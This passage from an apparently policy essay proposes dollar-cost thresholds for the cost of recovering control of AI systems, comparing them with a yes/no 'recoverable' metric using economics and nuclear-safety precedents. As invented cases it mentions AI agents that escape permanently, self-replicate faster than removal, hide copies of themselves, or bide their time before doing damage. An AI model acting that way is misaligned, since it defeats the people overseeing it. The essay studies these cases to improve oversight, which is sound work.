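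A yes/no record would correctly show "recoverable" in both month eight and month ten, since people could still stop the system. But by month ten, stopping it would cost more than the harm they expect to avert, so an operator who only compares costs will leave it running, with a one-in-ten chance of a \$20 billion disaster. If the recovery action works only nine times in ten, such an operator would spend at most \$1.8 billion on it, and the cost of recovery reaches that limit in less than eight months.

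People also need time to act. The Pentagon took about seven months to remove Claude. An operator who expects to need that long should start while $C$ is still about \$1.17 billion, only two months into this example.

The date depends heavily on the inputs. Doubling the chance of harm doubles the limit and delays the date by nine months, while halving it makes stopping barely worthwhile even at the start. The potential harm may also grow as more people use the system. If it grows by 5% a month, $C$ takes about two years to reach the limit, and if it grows as fast as $C$, stopping is always worthwhile. A regulator who tracked only the cost of recovery could therefore raise an alarm too early.

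### The value of keeping options open

The calculation so far treats the decision as stop now or never. People can also wait and learn more. Suppose a test in a year's time will show for certain whether the system has the fault, and that it will do no harm before then. The same invented system then gives these results:

| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never stop it | \$2 billion |
| Stop it now | \$1 billion |
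| Let integration grow, and stop the system only if the test finds the fault | \$250 million |
| Freeze integration, and stop the system only if the test finds the fault | \$100 million |

In the third plan, $C$ has grown to \$2.5 billion by the time the test is done, which is above the old limit. But if the test finds the fault, the harm is certain and the limit rises to \$20 billion, so shutting down is still worth the cost. With integration frozen, the same shutdown costs only \$1 billion, so freezing is better if a year without new connections costs users less than \$150 million.

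Economists worked out the principle for environmental decisions. In 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and a paper by Claude Henry showed that people have an extra reason to delay a step they can't undo if they may learn more later. This extra benefit of waiting is called quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. When people build software around an AI model, deeper integration is the step that is hard to undo. They can still do it next year if they wait, but reversing it may cost more than they would pay.

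The value of keeping options open is therefore a reason to act before $C$ reaches the stopping limit. If continued growth also carried a 20% chance that the system would become irrecoverable within the year, letting it grow would cost \$600 million on average, and freezing it would be worth up to \$500 million. The early action this supports is fairly mild, however, because stopping the system at once costs ten times as much as freezing it. Stopping immediately is the best plan only if there is more than about a 47% chance that a faulty system does its damage before the test.

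The same argument applies to removing a system. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990) argues that firms can't get back most of what they invest, so they have reason to wait for information before they spend. A hospital that spends \$2 million on replacing its scheduling model won't get the money back if the old model turns out to have been sound. Removal is therefore partly irreversible too, which gives the hospital a reason to wait. It has much less reason to delay a pause on new connections, which it can lift in an afternoon.

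Another qualification is that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn with time, whether or not they went ahead with development, as Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value*. But developers learn a lot about an AI model's faults from having many people use it, so a freeze may slow the learning that was supposed to justify it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the irreversibility effect applies more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to accept less in one period for more in another.

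### Waiting for damage

Forecasting harm may be impossible in the middle of an incident. Gruetzemacher's rule doesn't require a forecast, because it allows drastic containment once an incident has done about as much damage as containment would. The rule seems odd at first, since containment can't undo past damage. For example, if an incident has cost \$50 billion and is over, there is nothing left to contain.

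Yet the ski rental problem from computer science provides a good defence of the rule. A skier who doesn't know how long the season will last can rent skis until the rent adds up to the purchase price, and then buy a pair. The total is never more than twice what the skier would have paid with perfect foresight. Suppose containment would cost \$100 billion. If the incident would have ended by itself at \$60 billion, officials who follow the rule don't intervene, which is the best they could have done. If it would have reached \$1 trillion, they lose \$100 billion to the incident and \$100 billion to containment, twice what they would have lost by acting at the start.

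That guarantee depends on containment costing the same throughout and still working at the end. Copies may spread while officials wait, which would make containment more expensive or impossible. A system that works against people might also do almost no damage until it is ready, in which case a rule based on past damage would never allow containment in time. Gruetzemacher seems to recognise this for his most drastic class of measures, such as shutting down power. There he compares the cost with the threat rather than the damage so far, and asks for very reliable verification and authorisation at the highest political level.

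The rule also permits more damage as dependence grows. If people come to rely on a network so heavily that cutting it would cost \$500 billion instead of \$100 billion, the damage must be five times as large before the rule allows the cut. Accepting that damage may be the right choice in an emergency, but the higher threshold is a good reason to limit the cost of recovery beforehand.

### Information that a yes/no answer discards

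Medical researchers used to divide patients into two groups, such as high and normal blood pressure, even when they had exact measurements. In a 2006 article, the statisticians Douglas Altman and Patrick Royston explained that splitting the data at the median loses as much statistical power as discarding a third of the patients. It also makes two patients with nearly the same blood pressure look very different if they fall on opposite sides of the line.

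A yes/no end state is a much more extreme split, because almost every system falls on the same side. For a quantity with a bell-shaped distribution, the share of the information that survives a split is

$$\frac{\varphi^2}{s(1-s)},$$

where $s$ is the share of cases above the line and $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve there. A split at the median keeps 64%. If only one system in a hundred is above the line, the split keeps 7%. Real costs of recovery won't follow a bell curve exactly, even on a logarithmic scale, but the loss would be large under most plausible assumptions.

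Cost thresholds also sort a continuous quantity into groups, so the same criticism applies to them, though less strongly. If the quantity follows a bell curve, three well-placed thresholds preserve about 88% of the information. Regulators can avoid most of the remaining loss by publishing the estimate along with its level.

The discarded information matters most when people compare safeguards. Suppose System B's operator can spend \$500 million a year on one of two safeguards. A hardware lock would halve the frequency of irrecoverable events and change nothing else. A tested substitute would prevent half of the recoverable events above \$100 billion, saving about \$1.5 billion a year. The substitute would not improve the yes/no metric at all, even though it would save about three times what it costs.

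### Arbitrary lines and false precision

Any cost threshold treats some similar systems differently, such as those with recovery costs of \$9.9 billion and \$10.1 billion when the threshold is \$10 billion. Lawmakers have accepted such cut-offs before. As Jackson and colleagues note, California's Senate Bill 53 defines a catastrophic risk by whether it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over \$1 billion in damage. Yes/no definitions of lost control also have cut-offs, but they are harder to see because they depend on words like "reliably" and "extremely". The NRC's method makes cut-offs less abrupt by putting an accident in two categories, and assessing it under both, if its range of uncertainty crosses the boundary between them. The same approach could work for recovery costs.

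A worse problem is that a number can look more exact than it is. In the mid-1960s, one contractor's figures implied up to one major accident every 500 years of nuclear reactor operation, while a second estimate put the yearly probability between one in 100 million and one in 10 million billion. Later, General Electric, which built reactors, calculated that the chance of a reactor failing to shut down when needed was less than one in 400 trillion. Experts in three countries thought it was between one in 100 and one in 10,000. Wellock reports that Stephen Hanauer, a government adviser, complained of "fake probabilities".

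But this history counts at least as much against the yes/no metric, since all of these estimates were of how often the worst outcome would happen. Showing with 95% confidence that a system becomes irrecoverable less than once in 10,000 years would take about 30,000 system-years of observation without a case. Showing with the same confidence that costs pass \$1 billion less than once in ten years would take only about 30 system-years without a case. People can check only the low-cost end of an exceedance curve, and a yes/no end state leaves that end out.

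Checking cost estimates for low-cost recoveries doesn't validate the estimates for high-cost ones. The specialists convened by Jackson and colleagues warned that adding detail to a model with poor data can create a false sense of accuracy. They also thought many current risk models give only lower bounds, because the models cover only some of the ways things can go wrong. A lower bound may be good enough for choosing between safeguards, since two models can disagree about the amount of damage and still rank the safeguards in the same order. But it is a poor basis for declaring that a system is below a threshold. For that, regulators should use a cautious upper estimate and accept that they will sometimes intervene unnecessarily.

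### Gaming and useful systems

When a cost estimate has consequences, people have reasons to change it. A developer could register one model as five products, each below the threshold. It could count a system as recovered once it has been stopped, even if customers need it replaced, or run its recovery drills on Sundays, when usage is low. Employees might not mention the agents they have built if declaring them means more paperwork. General Electric's estimate shows how far an interested party's figure can differ from everyone else's.

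Some operators would exaggerate the cost instead. An operator that wants to keep its system could claim that removal would cost so much that no regulator should order it. Being officially hard to remove could also be an advantage if customers took it to mean that the government would never let the system fail. But operators would tend to give low figures in routine reports and high ones when removal is being considered, so a regulator could hold them to their earlier figures.

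Regulators can close other loopholes by setting the same recovered state, required probability and deadline for everyone, and by adding up the costs of products that share a model, much as the reactor method adds up accident sequences. They would still rely on operators for the inventory. People can also game a yes/no standard, for example by staging a shutdown test that the system is certain to pass, but they have less reason to while the answer is almost always "recoverable".

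Thresholds may also penalise systems for being useful, since losing a more valuable system costs people more. As with the power grid, a high cost alone doesn't show that anything is wrong. However, an operator can often lower the cost without reducing use. At four times its original use, the hospital scheduling model would cost \$5.6 billion to remove in an emergency. If a tested substitute cut the wait by two-thirds, as in the earlier example, from 240 days to 80, the cost would fall to \$4 billion. A \$5 billion threshold would then push the hospitals to prepare a substitute without making them use the model less. A small hospital might not be able to afford the preparation, so the rule would favour large hospitals unless hospitals shared the preparation.

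### Extinction and sudden jumps

Many people find it absurd to put human extinction on the same scale as a payments outage, and doing so can produce rankings that hardly anyone would accept. The dollar scale by Stix and colleagues ends at \$550 trillion. If extinction is priced at that amount, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of it has an expected cost of \$550 million a year, so an outage that reliably cost \$600 million a year would rank as the bigger problem. A higher price for extinction would only raise the cost at which an outage outranks it.

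Keeping irrecoverable events in a separate category avoids such comparisons, but someone still has to decide how much preventing one is worth. If System B's operator buys the \$500 million hardware lock, it pays that much each year to lower the annual chance of an irrecoverable event by one in 20,000, which implies that preventing one is worth at least \$10 trillion. A regulator would also have to define what the category includes. An irrecoverable computer virus could be merely a permanent nuisance, so the regulator would want to record how bad an outcome is as well as whether people could reverse it.

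A smooth scale can also mislead if the danger increases abruptly at some point. Copies that multiply can create such a point, but the cost of recovery rises before it is reached, so cost thresholds can still give some warning. In the earlier example, 10,000 copies each make 0.1 new copies a day, and responders spend \$10 million a day. The cost passes \$1 billion when the rate of removal drops to about 19% a day, while the yes/no answer changes only at 10%, where removal no longer outpaces copying. But if the system suddenly gets a much faster way to copy itself, it crosses both thresholds before anyone has done these calculations.

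Reactor engineers call this a "cliff-edge effect": a small change in the plant causes a dramatic change in its behaviour. The NRC asks applicants to look for such effects even among accidents too rare to fall within the target's frequency range. The equivalent for AI would be to record how close people are to a cliff edge as well as the dollar cost, for example by tracking the gap between the rates at which copies are removed and made. This would help only with cliff edges that someone has already thought of.

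### Three designs on the same cases

The three designs to compare are a yes/no metric, cost thresholds, and cost thresholds with a separate category for irrecoverable events. Suppose the yes/no design raises an alarm if a system is likely to become irrecoverable more than once in 5,000 years. The cost design raises an alarm if removing the system today would cost more than \$1 billion, or if the system's exceedance curve passes the simpler of the two limits above at \$1 billion, \$10 billion or \$100 billion. The combined design uses all of these tests.

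| Invented case | Yes/no only | Cost thresholds only | Cost thresholds and irrecoverable category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital model whose cost of recovery rises from \$0.95 billion to \$2.2 billion | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| System B, next to System A | No alarm for either | Alarm for B | Alarm for B |
| Research agent that costs \$5 million to remove but has a one-in-2,000 yearly chance of escaping for good | Alarm | No alarm | Alarm |
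| Payments system that would cost \$200 billion to remove and almost certainly never needs removing | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| Agent that hides copies of itself and shows no sign of it | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

Cost thresholds alone miss the research agent, which may be the most dangerous system in the table. That seems a sufficient reason not to replace the yes/no metric with them entirely. The combined design catches everything that either of the others catches, but it also inherits the doubtful alarm about the payments system. Whether this is acceptable depends on the response to an alarm. Ordering a shutdown would be a serious mistake, but it would be reasonable to ask for a tested exit plan for any system that would cost \$200 billion to remove.

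None of the designs helps with the hidden copies. An analyst who suspected that they existed could raise the estimated chance of an irrecoverable event, but only because of monitoring evidence or general caution.

The Kemmerer reactor offers a partial precedent for the separate category. To deal with accidents too rare for the target line, TerraPower plans to examine any scenario with a dose above 1,000 rem at the site boundary, however unlikely. It has found none so far, according to the *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* (2025) by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews applications for the NRC. The committee observed that the application didn't make clear what standard such scenarios would have to meet. A category for irrecoverable AI systems could easily end up just as vague.

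### Who measures, and what crossing a line requires

A threshold does little if nobody has to do anything when a system crosses it. This is one possible set for the combined design, with levels chosen for illustration:

| Threshold | What to measure | Who measures it | What crossing it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of recovery above \$1 billion | The least costly action with a 0.90 chance of success in 60 days, from an inventory and a yearly drill | The operator, with an outside auditor repeating part of the inventory | The operator keeps a tested exit plan and reports new connections |
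| Cost likely to reach the stopping limit before people could remove the system | The cost, its growth, the time removal takes, and the chance and size of the harm | The sector's regulator, using figures from every operator | Operators add no new connections until the cost or the chance of harm falls |
| Cost above the stopping limit | A cautious upper estimate of the cost, and a new estimate of the harm | The regulator and an evaluator who has never worked for the developer | A named official sets a date for reducing the cost or the risk, or publishes the reasons for keeping the system as it is |
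| Irrecoverable more than once in 5,000 years, or any plausible route to a catastrophe that people couldn't reverse | Whether any action reaches 0.90, who holds the weights, and whether people can remove copies faster than new ones appear | A government technical body, starting from the developer's own analysis | The developer makes no new copies and grants no new permissions until an action qualifies |

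In the third row, removal isn't justified because it would cost more than the harm people expect it to avert. The useful step is to bring the cost back under the limit or make the harm less likely. If new evidence raises the estimated chance of harm, the limit rises too, and removal may become worthwhile.

The division of work follows suggestions from Jackson and colleagues' workshop. Some participants wanted developers to produce at least the basic risk model, since they know their systems best, and outside evaluators to challenge it with independent information. An organisation that helps a developer with its risk model shouldn't also audit it. Participants also preferred to update estimates after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable model, and not only on fixed dates. Losing a substitute or discovering copies of the AI system on outside servers should likewise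 prompt an update to the estimated cost of recovery.

All this work takes people, and the participants worried that risk modelling already has too few to keep up with new risks. A regulator with a small staff might begin with the first row of the table, which uses information that operators should have anyway, and the last row, which covers the systems for which a late answer would do the most damage.
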